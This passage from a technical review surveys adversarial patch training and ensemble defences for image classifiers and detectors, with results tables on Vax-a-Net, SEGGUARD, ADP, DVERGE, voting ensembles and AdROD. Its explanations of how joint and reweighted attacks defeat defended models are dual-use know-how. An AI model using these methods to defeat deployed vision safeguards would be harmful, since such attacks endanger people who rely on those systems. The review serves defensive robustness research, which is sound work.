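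3. For the first 500 epochs (training rounds), only the generator learns. Its weights move in the direction that lowers the classifier's loss for the target class. By the end of this stage, its patches succeed about 80% of the time.
4. After that, the generator and the classifier take turns, with one update each per batch of images.

The classifier's loss has three parts:

loss(patched image, true class) + loss(clean image, true class) + 2 · loss(clean image of target class, target class)

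Without the third part, the classifier could resist "wallaby" patches by never predicting "wallaby". The results on clean images rule out this shortcut. VGG-19's accuracy on the ten target classes rose from 61.6% to 90.8%, probably because the third part gave it extra training on those classes. Inception-ResNet-v2's accuracy over all 1,000 classes rose slightly, from 78.8% to 80.3%, and Gittings and colleagues report that the other two networks also maintained their accuracy on clean images. The training took two to three hours per network on one graphics processor.

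### New patches against the finished classifiers

Gittings and colleagues tested the finished networks with patches they optimised using Brown and colleagues' method, not the generator. They made "old" patches on the undefended version of each network and "new" patches on the defended version. The table shows how often each network predicted the target class and how often it was still correct.

| Network, patch size | Target class, undefended | Target class, defended, new patches | Correct, undefended | Correct, defended, old patches | Correct, defended, new patches |
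|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, 10% of image | 91.0% | 5.3% | 4.1% | 64.2% | 41.0% |
| VGG-19, 25% | 99.0% | 38.5% | 0.6% | 49.5% | 14.7% |
| Inception-v3, 10% | 88.0% | 4.7% | 6.8% | 68.4% | 51.3% |
| Inception-v3, 25% | 97.9% | 33.2% | 1.4% | 54.1% | 23.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, 10% | 88.4% | 0.4% | 9.3% | 75.0% | 60.7% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, 25% | 94.9% | 18.0% | 2.3% | 64.2% | 35.0% |

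With patches of 10%, the attack almost never produced the target class. But VGG-19 classified only 41% of the images correctly, compared with about 69% without a patch. A patch optimised to cause any error, rather than one particular wrong answer, might have lowered accuracy further.

Large patches hide part of the object, which explains only some of the lost accuracy. VGG-19 was 49.5% accurate with old patches covering 25% of the image, but 14.7% accurate with new patches of the same size.

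Gittings and colleagues see the comparison of old and new patches as evidence that the networks didn't just learn to hide their gradients. Training can produce a network whose gradients no longer point towards effective attacks, which is called gradient masking. If that had happened, new patches would tend to work worse than old ones. Instead, they lowered accuracy more in every comparison, which is fairly good evidence against severe gradient masking.

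A second attack used a deep image prior, which fits an untrained network to output a single patch and so tends to produce textures like those in natural photographs. At a patch size of 10%, it did slightly less damage than the first attack to VG​G-19 and Inception-v3, but it lowered Inception-ResNet-v2 to 54.6%, compared with 60.7% under the first attack. The training therefore also protected the networks against patches made by other methods. The tests didn't include patches made for a different architecture, and they used the same ten target classes as the training, so they don't show how well the networks would resist patches aimed at the other 990 classes.

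Gittings and colleagues also printed a patch with the target class "potpie" and took 126 photographs of it on or near objects. The undefended VGG network classified 84 of the photographs as "potpie" and 9 correctly, while the defended one classified 5 as "potpie" and 71 correctly. The published attack success rates, 90.3% and 6.6%, exclude photographs that received any other label. Across all 126, the rates are 67% and 4%, and the defended network was correct on 56%. The study mentions only one printed patch, apparently made for the undefended network, so the test of the defended network was probably a transfer test.

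### Learning where to put the patch

Vax-a-Net pastes its patches at random positions. Li and Ji's generator chooses a position as well as a pattern for each photograph. An encoder network summarises the photograph, and two smaller networks use this summary, one to output the pattern and the other to output two coordinates:

position = tanh( network output / β )

The tanh function keeps each coordinate between −1 and 1, so it stays inside the image. The number β controls how quickly a coordinate approaches the edge as the network's output grows.

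Li and Ji move the patch using bilinear interpolation, which computes each pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours. This lets the patch shift by a fraction of a pixel, so the gradient shows which direction would raise the classifier's loss. If the patch could move only by whole pixels, its position would change in jumps and have no useful gradient.

Patches covering 2% of the photograph fooled an undefended face recogniser 76.4% of the time when the generator chose their positions, and 58.8% of the time when the positions were random. Much of the improvement seems to come from learning to place patches near the eyes, since the best of 25 fixed positions was near the eyes and had a success rate of 73.9%.

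For adversarial training, Li and Ji started with a generator and a classifier that were already trained, then updated them in turn. The generator learned to raise the classifier's loss on the true class, and the classifier learned to lower it. The patches covered about 10% of each face or ImageNet photograph and 5% of each traffic sign. The table compares the resulting classifiers with three alternatives, using the strongest version of each attack in their main test.

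| Test | No defence | Trained on faint changes | Trained on rectangles | Trained with generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, no attack | 98.9% | 97.3% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| Faces, patterned glasses | 0.0% | 36.6% | 85.9% | 94.9% |
| Traffic signs, no attack | 98.7% | 97.5% | 92.9% | 98.5% |
| Traffic signs, stickers | 24.3% | 42.5% | 90.8% | 94.6% |
| ImageNet, no attack | 76.6% | 62.4% | 62.0% | 62.2% |
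| ImageNet, patch covering 5% | 0.1% | 12.0% | 50.6% | 53.2% |

Training with the generator gave the best accuracy under all three attacks, though on ImageNet its lead over training with rectangles was under three points. It also lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by 14 points, a drop that Vax-a-Net avoided. The patches may not be the cause, because training on faint changes lowered clean accuracy just as much. Li and Ji trained on only 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten per class, while Gittings and colleagues used the full set of 1.2 million.

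The advantage of training with the generator over training on rectangles almost disappeared in another test on faces, where generated patches covered 10% of each photograph. The recogniser trained with the generator correctly identified 88.2% of the 470 test photographs, and the one trained on rectangles identified 86.9%, a difference of about six photographs.

The recogniser trained with the generator was also right on 94.6% of faces when projected gradient descent could change every pixel by up to 8/255. That accuracy looks suspiciously high, and the recogniser trained on rectangles was right on none. Li and Ji suggest that the many local patches seen during training together act something like an attack on the whole image. But rectangles also appear in many places during training, and training on them gave no such protection.

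Li and Ji's attack may have been weak. A recogniser trained on faint changes scored 96.1% against it, while a similar one scored 74% at the same limit in the work of Wu and colleagues. Gradient masking is another possible explanation. Li and Ji could have checked for it by trying patches made on the undefended network, as Gittings and colleagues did, but they report no such test.

### The method on object detectors

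*Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, 2021) extended Vax-a-Net to detectors. Its patches make a detector report an object that isn't there. Training changed the detectors' mean average precision on clean images by less than one point.

Old patches lowered a Faster R-CNN detector's score to 3.9% before training but only to 33.1% after training. With a patch of random noise, the trained detector scored 36.4%, so optimising the old patches accounted for little of the remaining damage. But when Gittings and colleagues optimised new patches on the trained detector, its score fell to 5.6%. The most resistant detector, a large Mask R-CNN, scored 14.9% against this attack, compared with 4.4% without the training.

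Gittings and colleagues attribute the gap between old and new patches to the generator, which probably didn't produce enough different attacks during training, perhaps because it trained too briefly or with an unsuitable optimiser.

### How a stuck generator makes a defence look strong

Suppose striped patches and spotted patches each fool a ship classifier on 80% of frigates, and the generator produces only stripes. The classifier learns to ignore stripes, and the generator's success rate falls to 5%. If no small change to the stripes works any better, gradient updates won't move the generator from stripes to spots. The attack now fails 95% of the time in training, but an attacker who starts a new search and finds spots can still fool the classifier on 80% of frigates.

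In symbols, if L(θ, p) is the average loss over photographs and positions for a classifier with weights θ and a universal patch p, then

average over z of L(θ, G(z)) ≤ max over p of L(θ, p)

where G(z) is the patch that the generator makes from random numbers z. The trainer sees the left side, but robustness depends on the right. The left side falls when the classifier improves, but it also falls when the generator gets worse.

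Vax-a-Net's training curves don't distinguish a stronger classifier from a weaker generator. As training went on, the generator became less successful against the current classifier and, erratically, against the original one. Gittings and colleagues attribute the second decline to the growing difference between the two classifiers. A weakening generator would produce the same curves, so only the tests with separately optimised patches show that the classifier improved.

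Li and Ji's experiments with β show that testing with only a bad generator can make an undefended face recogniser seem to resist most attacks. With β = 3,000, the generator fooled the recogniser on 88.4% of photographs. With β = 100, it got stuck placing patches in the corners and succeeded on only 15.6%.

Other generators also fail this way, and researchers call it mode collapse. *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models* (2021) describes a text generator trained to fool a classifier that separates human replies from machine-written ones. The generator came to produce similar replies that worked in most conversations, which made the training inefficient and the classifier less robust.

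The choice of loss may contribute to the problem. In *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, Baytaş and Deb (2021) argue that a generator that takes the image as input can overfit to one subtle change around it, especially if it learns by maximising the classifier's usual loss. Li and Ji's generator fits this description, although Baytaş and Deb studied faint changes to the whole image rather than patches. Baytaş and Deb's own generator takes only random numbers as input and learns to push the classifier's internal features for attacked images away from those for clean ones.

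Wei, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches*, address the lack of variety in positions. They object that methods such as Li and Ji's look for a single position per image, although the effective positions form several clusters. Their network outputs a probability distribution p over positions, and they train it to maximise

E[ loss(position) − λ · log p(position) ]

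The average of −log p is the entropy, which falls as the probability concentrates on one spot, so the second term, weighted by λ, rewards the network for spreading out its positions. Wei and colleagues report that training on positions drawn from such distributions made face recognisers much more robust. They used fixed patterns, such as cartoon stickers, so the method adds variety only in position.

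### A small generator and a large one

The clearest evidence that the training generator matters comes from segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. In *SEGGUARD* (2024), Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse trained three street-scene segmentation networks alongside generators of different sizes. The table shows results for one of the networks, DDRNet, against patches designed to insert a chosen class into the scene. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of that class divided by their combined area, so 1 is perfect. It excludes the pixels under the patch.

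| Training of DDRNet | Attack with a generator | Attack by direct optimisation of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Alongside a small generator | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Alongside a large generator | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The network trained with the small generator looks almost immune to generated patches, but directly optimised patches defeat it. Training with the large generator closed this gap. Generator size mattered less for the other two networks, whose scores against directly optimised patches rose from 0.57 to 0.66 and from 0.65 to 0.77 with the larger one. Performance on clean images changed by at most 0.02 for all three networks.

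A generator can have a high success rate without producing varied patches. Gittings and colleagues also trained generators that take a class as input and make patches to erase it from the scene. Whichever of the 19 classes they chose, the patches damaged the same set of classes, so the input made practically no difference. On all three networks, the generated patches still did more overall damage than patches optimised separately for each class. Gittings and colleagues suggest that the loss did nothing to discourage attacking all classes at once.

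### New generators against finished models

SEGGUARD comes closest to testing a defence with a fresh generator. Gittings and colleagues gave the attacking generators full access to the finished networks, but they don't state whether these generators started from random weights or from those used in the defence. A generator that continued from the defence could keep missing the same weaknesses. Li and Ji likewise don't state whether they retrained their generator before measuring the 88.2% accuracy on faces. If they reused the one from training, the figure mainly shows that the recogniser had learned to resist that particular generator.

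The tests of Vax-a-Net and its extension to detectors used patches optimised one at a time. Such direct optimisation can miss strong patterns that a generator finds. When the goal was any kind of error, a generator lowered the undefended DDRNet's score, averaged over all classes, to 0.26, while direct optimisation lowered it only to 0.53. On another network, ICNet, direct optimisation was the stronger attack, lowering the score to 0.30, compared with 0.49 for the generator.

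None of these studies trained one generator against several classifiers that had finished this kind of training, and no other published work appears to have done so. An attacker could use the same method that Løkken and colleagues used against four undefended ship classifiers.

It's hard to predict how well this would work. Models trained alongside similar generators may share weaknesses. Wei and colleagues found that the positions where a sticker fooled four face recognisers overlapped, though none of the four had a patch defence. But each model adapts to its own generator, so the models might end up with different weaknesses. Gittings and colleagues already had three defended ImageNet classifiers to try it on.

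## Do ensembles hold when all members are attacked together?

Combining undefended classifiers gives almost no protection when the attacker optimises against all of them together. In the tests below, ensembles of adversarially trained classifiers did slightly better than a comparable single network, keeping one to eight percentage points more robust accuracy.

These studies all tested faint changes to the whole image, not patches. Their reasoning applies to patches better than their numbers do. To attack an ensemble with a patch, the attacker only has to replace x + δ with A(p, x, l, t) in the joint objective. The ensemble still combines its members' answers as before, and the same flaws can mislead the attacker's search. But a patch changes fewer pixels by much larger amounts, so robust accuracy could be higher or lower than in these studies. Members trained only on faint changes would probably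 resist patches poorly, as Wu and colleagues' face recognisers did.

### Do weak defences add up?

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences make a strong one. They attacked three combinations with full knowledge of each:

- **Feature squeezing** runs one classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer colours and on a smoothed copy. It rejects the image if the answers differ too much. Reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few.
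- **Specialists** are 20 classifiers of handwritten digits that each know only some of the ten classes. A further classifier knows all ten. If they disagree, the system's confidence falls and it can reject the image.
- **Three detectors**, from three different research groups, look for signs of an attack. The system rejects an image if any one of them flags it.

The attack on the specialists was a plain joint attack, which summed the losses of every classifier that could output the target class. The table shows the average distortion the attacker needed, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes on a brightness scale of 0 to 1.

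| Defence | Images | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specialists | Digits | 1.38 | not given | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not given | 0.18 |

The attacks on feature squeezing and on the specialists succeeded on every image. He et al. describe all these distortions as small. That's fair for CIFAR-10, where a distortion of 0.60 is about 1% of the brightness range per pixel, but the distortion of 4.76 on the digits is about 17%, which a person would notice.

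On CIFAR-10, fooling feature squeezing took less distortion than fooling its strongest part, colour reduction, alone, which looks odd. A pattern that fools the combination must produce nearly the same wrong answer with and without colour reduction, so it should almost always fool the colour-reduced classifier too. The search against that classifier alone probably missed patterns with less distortion.

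Low transfer between the detectors wasn't enough to stop a joint attack, which got past all three with 60% more distortion than was needed to fool an undefended network. Patterns made against the third detector alone fooled the other two only 21% and 18% of the time, and patterns made against either of those two fooled the other about half the time.

A later defence combined 72 networks, each trained on images transformed in a different way, such as by rotation, blurring or heavy compression. In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020) separated transformations an attacker can undo, such as rotation, from irreversible ones, such as blurring. Against ensembles with only reversible transformations, they optimised a pattern on one carefully chosen member and then undid that member's transformation. With projected gradient descent, this attack lowered the ensemble's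 accuracy to 33% on average. Merging patterns from all the members lowered it further.

Ensembles with irreversible transformations kept about 50%, roughly ten points more than those with reversible ones, and adding members made little difference. Liao and colleagues conclude that the remaining robustness comes mainly from the irreversible transformations. However, they attacked those ensembles only with transferred patterns, because they couldn't carry a pattern back through the transformation. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a standard way round this, in which the attacker runs the real transformation forwards but computes the gradient as if a simpler, differentiable function stood in its place. Because Liao and colleagues didn't try this attack, the 50% is an upper limit on the robustness of these ensembles.

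### Training the members to differ

If members share weaknesses, an obvious remedy is to train them to differ. In 2019, Pang, Xu and colleagues proposed adaptive diversity promoting, or ADP, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*. ADP lets the members agree on the correct class but spreads out their confidences in the wrong ones. It scales each member's confidences in the wrong classes to a vector of length one, and measures diversity by the squared volume that these vectors span. For two members whose vectors form an angle θ, this is

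diversity = 1 − cos²θ

Suppose the classes are frigate, cruise ship and ferry, and the photograph shows a frigate. The diversity is 1 if one member puts all its confidence outside "frigate" in "cruise ship" and the other puts all of it in "ferry", and 0 if both put it all in "cruise ship". Training rewards higher diversity so that a pattern should push the members towards different wrong answers, leaving "frigate" with the highest average confidence.

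This can't work for a classifier that only separates military from civilian ships, because with only one wrong class, every member's vector is the same and the diversity is always 0. The diversity is also always 0 when an ensemble has more members than there are wrong classes.

Other methods constrain the members' loss gradients. Deng and Mu (2023) describe one, transferability reduced smooth training (TRS), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*. TRS penalises members whose gradients point in similar directions and keeps the gradients small so that the loss changes slowly.

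Separating the gradients makes it harder to transfer a pattern from one member to another, but it does much less against a joint attack. Suppose M members have loss gradients of equal length, all at right angles. A small step along one gradient leaves the other losses unchanged, so nothing transfers. But a step of the same length along the sum of the gradients raises every loss at once, at

1/√M of the rate of an attack on one member alone.

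That is 71% for two members and 35% for eight. The calculation holds only for small steps, but it shows that the attacker can make up the difference with a moderately larger change. With two members, some step will raise both losses unless their gradients are exactly opposite.

DVERGE, a third method, targets the weaknesses more directly by searching for changes that exploit those of one member and training the others to classify the changed images correctly. This resembles adversarial training, except that each member trains on attacks against the others.

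### Averaging can mislead the attacker's search

Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and lowered the accuracy of all of them. Most were no more robust than an undefended network, though almost all had already passed tests that their inventors considered adaptive. Three of the thirteen were ensembles: ADP, one that combined networks computing at different numerical precisions, and one that combined many two-class classifiers through an error-correcting code.

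A better search was the main improvement in the attack on ADP. Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying several algorithms and settings, with enough steps and repetitions. The following example shows why this can matter so much for an ensemble that averages confidences.

Suppose two ship classifiers look at a frigate, and the gap between their logits for "military" and "civilian" is 10 for the first and 1 for the second. Their confidences in "military" are 0.99995 and 0.73. The rate at which a confidence c changes with the gap is

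c · (1 − c)

which is about 0.00005 for the first classifier and 0.20 for the second. If a pattern can move both gaps equally fast, the second classifier counts over 4,000 times as much in the gradient of the average. The search therefore spends its steps on the second classifier, long after that classifier has changed its answer. Only when the second gap has fallen to about −10 do both classifiers count equally. By then, the attacker may have run out of steps or used up the permitted change, and the first classifier may still be right.

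This is a form of gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that many published defences relied on some kind of masked gradient, of which they identified several, and they bypassed seven of the nine defences they examined.

Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) report figures in *Strength in Numbers* that fit this explanation. They averaged the confidences of two undefended networks on CIFAR-10 and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255. The ensemble kept 38% accuracy against 20 steps of projected gradient descent but only 2% against 500 steps. Patterns made against entirely different networks lowered its accuracy to 22%, so they did more damage than the 20-step attack. A direct attack should do at least as well as a transferred one, so the 38% was a sign that the 20-step search had failed.

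The attacker can avoid the problem by working with the logits. Grefenstette and colleagues use the loss

logit(correct class) − highest logit of any wrong class

and minimise its average over the members. In the ship example, this loss is just the gap. It falls at the same rate whether the gap starts at 10 or at 1, so a confident classifier no longer disappears from the gradient.

The attacker can also change how much each member counts during the search. Yu, Gao and Xu proposed such a reweighting attack in *MORA* (2022) because standard attacks considerably overestimated the robustness of ensembles. Their slides on the work describe the ensembles as notably difficult for gradient-based attacks. Adding up the members' gradients can work against the attacker if training has made them point in different directions. With reweighting, most of the ensembles they tested fell to nearly 0% accuracy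 on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by 0.02, or about 5/255.

How much weight an attacker should give each member depends on how the ensemble combines their outputs. An attacker who has to fool every member should stop optimizing against those already fooled, as Perdomo and Singer do with their reverse hinge loss. Grefenstette and colleagues tried limiting each member's loss in a similar way, but found that it weakened their attacks. They were attacking an ensemble that averages its members' outputs, where continuing to optimize against a fooled member can help because its confident wrong output can outweigh members that are still right.

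### The same ensembles under several attacks

Deng and Mu tested several of these methods under the same conditions. Each ensemble had eight ResNet-20 networks, which are quite small, and the attacker could change each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks that includes stronger versions of projected gradient descent. GAL is an earlier method that, like TRS, separates the members' gradients.

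| Method | No attack | Black-box attack | Projected gradient descent | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, highest confidence counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRS | 83.2% | 39.2% | 12.3% | 9.1% | 7.7% |
| GAL | 80.9% | 54.9% | 41.7% | 36.8% | 9.3% |
| ADP | 82.1% | 52.9% | 39.6% | 35.5% | 27.7% |
| DVERGE | 85.1% | 57.3% | 41.4% | 39.2% | 35.2% |

Every column except the last averages the members' confidences. The last column uses the highest confidence that any member gives each class, so a single confident but wrong member can decide the answer. This rule lowered GAL's accuracy from 36.8% to 9.3%. Under the same rule, GAL had 32% accuracy against projected gradient descent, so a defender who stopped testing after that attack would have overestimated its accuracy by more than 20 points.

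The results for ADP and DVERGE look far better than those of Tramèr and colleagues or of Yu and colleagues, although the limit of 8/255 is higher than in *MORA*. Adversarial training probably explains the difference. Deng and Mu set out to explain why ensembles of *adversarially trained* classifiers are robust, and methods that only spread out the members' predictions would be unlikely to keep over 35% accuracy against AutoAttack. If so, the table doesn't show how much the differences between members add to robustness.

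### The dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) build an ensemble from a single network. The network receives an image at several resolutions with added noise, and the defence combines predictions from several of the network's layers. They report high robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without conventional adversarial training.

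Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, found that the defence's noise and its way of combining predictions both masked the gradients, and reported that adaptive attacks removed most of its robustness. In a 2025 reply, Fort pointed out that Zhang and colleagues' code had let some pixels change by up to 20 times the agreed limit. He reported that the defence kept some robustness when the attack stayed within the limit.

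Fort's correction shows that an attack can have errors too. A tester can catch this error by measuring the largest pixel change in the finished images. The correction doesn't rule out gradient masking, which was a separate finding.

### Adversarial training of the whole ensemble

Tramèr and colleagues warn that combining adversarial training with another defence can leave a model less robust than adversarial training alone. This happened in many of the combinations they examined, because the attack used in training was too weak. An ensemble that averages confidences could have the same problem if averaging makes it harder for the training attack to find patterns that fool the ensemble.

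Grefenstette and colleagues compared two ways of combining adversarial training with ensembles. In separate training, each network is trained on attacks against itself before the networks are combined. In joint training, each step generates an attack on the ensemble's averaged output and updates all the members on the resulting examples. The table gives accuracy under a 500-step projected gradient descent attack, with perturbations limited to 8/255.

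| System | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| One undefended network | 4% |
| Two undefended networks | 2% |
| One adversarially trained network | 44% |
| One adversarially trained network of about twice the size | 47% |
| Two networks, trained separately | 47% |
| Two networks, trained jointly | 52% |

Most of the robustness comes from adversarial training. Training the ensemble members separately gained three points over one network, but so did making the network larger. Training them jointly gained another five points with the same number of weights. It also raised accuracy on clean images to 87%, compared with 84% for a single adversarially trained network.

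Going from two members to four made little difference. Against 20 steps of projected gradient descent, both jointly trained ensembles kept about 52%.

Grefenstette and colleagues ran a stronger test on the four-member ensemble. They used projected gradient descent on the gap between logits, averaged over the members, and kept doubling the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling. The ensemble kept 49.7% accuracy. When they attacked each member separately in the same way, the best kept 43.9% and the worst 23.7%. The ensemble can do better than its best member because the attacker has to find one change that defeats the average, while each member faced a change made for it alone.

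To check for masked gradients, they also averaged the logits without applying the softmax. Accuracy was then 48.7%, so they don't expect the original ensemble's true accuracy to be much lower. They don't rule out a stronger attack.

On their own, the members of this ensemble classified only 49% to 79% of clean images correctly, compared with 88% for the ensemble. Joint training rewards a good average, so a member can do badly wherever the others make up for it. Such an ensemble shouldn't pick one member at random for each image, because its accuracy on clean images would fall to about 65%. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that members are more confident on images where they are robust and so count for more in the average there.

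### Does voting hold better than averaging?

When an ensemble decides by voting, a member's confidence doesn't affect the result. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* tested voting on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, with the attacker's perturbations limited to about 8/255. They included one network trained with the standard method by Mądry and colleagues, and two trained with variants called TRADES and MART.

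When the ensemble summed the logits of TRADES, MART and the standard network, its robust accuracy was 51.9%, lower than the 54.9% of its best member. TRADES and MART each classified about two-thirds of the attacked images correctly, but the standard network classified less than half correctly, and its wrong logits were large enough to outweigh those of the other two. When the same three networks voted instead, robust accuracy was 57.3%.

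Votes are hard to attack by gradient, because a tiny change to an image usually changes no votes at all. The study therefore introduces an attack on the weakest remaining member:

1. Find the members that still give the correct answer.
2. Among these, pick the one with the lowest confidence in the correct class.
3. Take one small step against that member.
4. Repeat until the majority is wrong or the steps run out.

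At each step, the attack targets whichever member is weakest. It is much more effective than simpler attacks. One attack that replaced the vote with summed logits left the ensemble with 77% accuracy. The same basic attack left 60% when aimed at the weakest member, and a version of AutoAttack aimed that way left 57.3%.

The next table compares voting ensembles with their best members under AutoAttack.

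| Three voting networks | Best member | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, three copies | 54.1% | 54.9% |
| Standard, MART and TRADES | 54.9% | 57.3% |
| Best combination from a pool of seven | 57.6% | 59.8% |

Using three networks instead of one triples the computation for a gain of one to two and a half points. Even this gain is somewhat uncertain, because the attack on a vote is newer and harder to optimise than an attack on one network. Changing the attack had already lowered the mixed ensemble's result by more than two points.

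The study attributes the better results of mixed ensembles to differences in training. It measures the similarity of attacks on two networks by the cosine of the angle between the changes they make to the input. The cosine averaged almost 0.5 for two copies of TRADES or MART, and 0.37 for one network of each. But it was only 0.24 for two copies of the standard network, so different starting weights can make the attacks differ as much as different training methods do. In an earlier round of tests, standard networks also gained the most from a vote among three networks trained the same way, about five points, compared with about three for TRADES or MART.

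An attacker can still make considerable progress against two networks at once even when the cosine between their attack directions is only 0.24. A step halfway between the two directions goes 79% as far along each as a step of the same length aimed at one network alone.

### Fooling every member at once

Adjusting the weights of the joint attack makes a clear difference when the ensemble's members are adversarially trained. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2023) attacked two sets of four such networks on CIFAR-10, one with four different architectures and the other with four ResNet-18s. The table gives the share of images on which the attack fooled all four networks, with the average success rate on a single network in brackets.

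| Attack | Four architectures | Four ResNet-18s |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 28.2% (48.3%) | 28.2% (48.8%) |
| Standard multi-objective method | 25.2% (44.8%) | 32.5% (52.2%) |
| Method of Bui and colleagues | 38.0% (51.1%) | 41.0% (57.3%) |

The standard multi-objective method searches for a step that raises all the losses at once. For the mixed set, it gave over half the weight to EfficientNet, whose gradients were much smaller than those of the other three. It fooled EfficientNet on 56% of images but GoogLeNet on only 37%.

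Bui and colleagues add a penalty that moves weight away from members the attack has already fooled. If s of m members are fooled, the penalty is

sum of w² over the fooled members + (1 − sum of w over the others)² / (m − s)

If two of four members are fooled and every weight is 0.25, the penalty is 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25. The penalty is zero if the two remaining members share all the weight. The attack still uses the original method alongside the penalty, to help keep the members it has already fooled. On the mixed set, the attack also did slightly better than the min-max attack of Wang and colleagues, which fooled all four networks on 35.8% of images.

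Using different architectures protected the ensemble surprisingly little. The best attack fooled all four models on 38% of images when their architectures differed and on 41% when all four were ResNet-18s.

The networks also tended to be wrong on the same images. If their errors had been independent, an average success rate of 51% would have made all four wrong on only about 7% of images, rather than 38%. On the other 62%, where the attack failed against at least one network, fewer than one of the four was wrong on average. A vote that fails only when at least three members are wrong would therefore have failed on between 38% and 55% of images. Part of the overlap may come from images that are hard to classify even without an attack, because Bui and colleagues count any wrong answer as a successful attack.

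A defender can use the same attack in training. Bui and colleagues trained an ensemble of a ResNet-18, a MobileNet and an EfficientNet on changes meant to fool every member. Its robust accuracy was 41.3%, compared with 37.4% after standard adversarial training, but its clean accuracy fell from 86.5% to 82.6%. With three MobileNets, robust accuracy rose from 32.8% to 38.2% and clean accuracy fell by about one point. They measured robust accuracy with projected gradient descent, and a stronger attack might narrow the gap between the two training methods.

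### Sharing out the hard examples

Deng and Mu take a different approach, called interactive global adversarial training. They attack the whole ensemble but train only one member on each attacked image, usually one that already handles it relatively well. The training program ranks the N members by their confidence in the correct class and gives the image to the member of rank r with probability

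2^(N − r) / (2^N − 1)

In an ensemble of eight, the best member gets the image about half the time and the second best about a quarter of the time. The loss also penalises the most confident wrong answers whenever the ensemble as a whole is wrong.

For ensembles trained with ADP, favouring the worst member in training worked less well than using the ranking rule or choosing members at random. Robust accuracy under projected gradient descent was 46.3% with the ranking rule, 42.6% with random choice, and 41.3% when the program favoured the worst member.

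Deng and Mu report relative improvements of up to 17%. The largest was for one method under projected gradient descent, where accuracy rose from 39.6% to 46.3%. Under AutoAttack, ADP gained 4.8 percentage points, DVERGE gained 0.3, and the two other methods they improved gained 1.8 and 0.1. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 1.3.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, an ensemble of two networks makes fewer errors on average than one network on pairs of similar images from different classes. These pairs stand in for attacked images. One condition is that each network handles such pairs acceptably at least 42.5% of the time. The theorem puts no bound on the damage from a pattern that an attacker optimises against both networks.

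### Ensemble adversarial training is a different method

Despite its name, ensemble adversarial training produces a single classifier. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) trains it on adversarial examples made against several other networks, which stay fixed during training. This is meant to keep the classifier from learning to weaken the attack used in training, for instance by masking its own gradients. Keeping the other networks fixed also means each training step takes less computation than in standard adversarial training.

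*Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that classifiers robust to adversarial examples transferred from some models were also robust to examples transferred from others. It cites tests by Xiao and colleagues, who introduced AdvGAN, in which classifiers trained with this method resisted generated attacks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. In these black-box attacks, the generator had no access to the defended classifier.

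Wiyatno and colleagues note that an attacker with access to the model can get past the defence with even a simple attack, which takes a small random step and then a single step along the gradient. They add that the classifier is slightly less accurate than after standard adversarial training and takes longer to train to a stable result. Training on examples generated on other models is therefore a poor substitute for training on attacks recomputed on the defended models when a joint attack uses the gradients of all of them.

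## Can an ensemble be built so that one pattern cannot reach every member?

An ensemble can be built so that one pattern cannot reach every member, as long as the pattern is small. If each vote depends on a different part of the image, a small patch can change only a limited number of votes, whatever it looks like. Another approach is to draw the members at random while the system runs, so the attacker can't know which ones will be used. Random draws have done well in several tests, but every member drawn still receives the whole pattern, and a better attack has already overturned some of the best results.

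### Ten new detectors for every frame

In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) protect a self-driving car's camera by generating ten new object detectors for each frame. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights, turns random noise into the detectors. The attacker may know everything about the system except the noise, which doesn't exist yet when he prints his patch.

A hypernetwork that outputs every weight of even a small YOLO detector needs 635 million parameters. AdROD instead keeps the pre-trained weights Θ of each layer and adds a small update:

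new weights = Θ + B · A

The matrix B has four columns and A has four rows, so for a layer of 256 by 256 weights, the hypernetwork outputs 2,048 numbers instead of 65,536. The whole hypernetwork shrinks to about 10 million parameters.

The same noise also determines how pixels are shuffled. The program divides the frame into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and rearranges the pixels within each block, in a different order for each colour channel. Each detector has its own shuffle and trains on images shuffled that way, so the patch reaches each detector scrambled differently. Training uses only clean images and penalises correlation between the weights of different detectors.

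Wu and colleagues tested the parts separately on photographs of stop signs, using a patch optimised against the undefended detector. The attack succeeds if the detector misses the sign, mislabels it or puts it in the wrong place. The last column gives mean average precision on clean images, where a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half (mAP50).

| Version | Attack success rate | mAP50, no attack |
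|---|---|---|
| Undefended detector | 0.728 | 0.562 |
| Undefended detector with shuffled pixels | 0.834 | 0.132 |
| Ten detectors, varied weights only | 0.613 | 0.544 |
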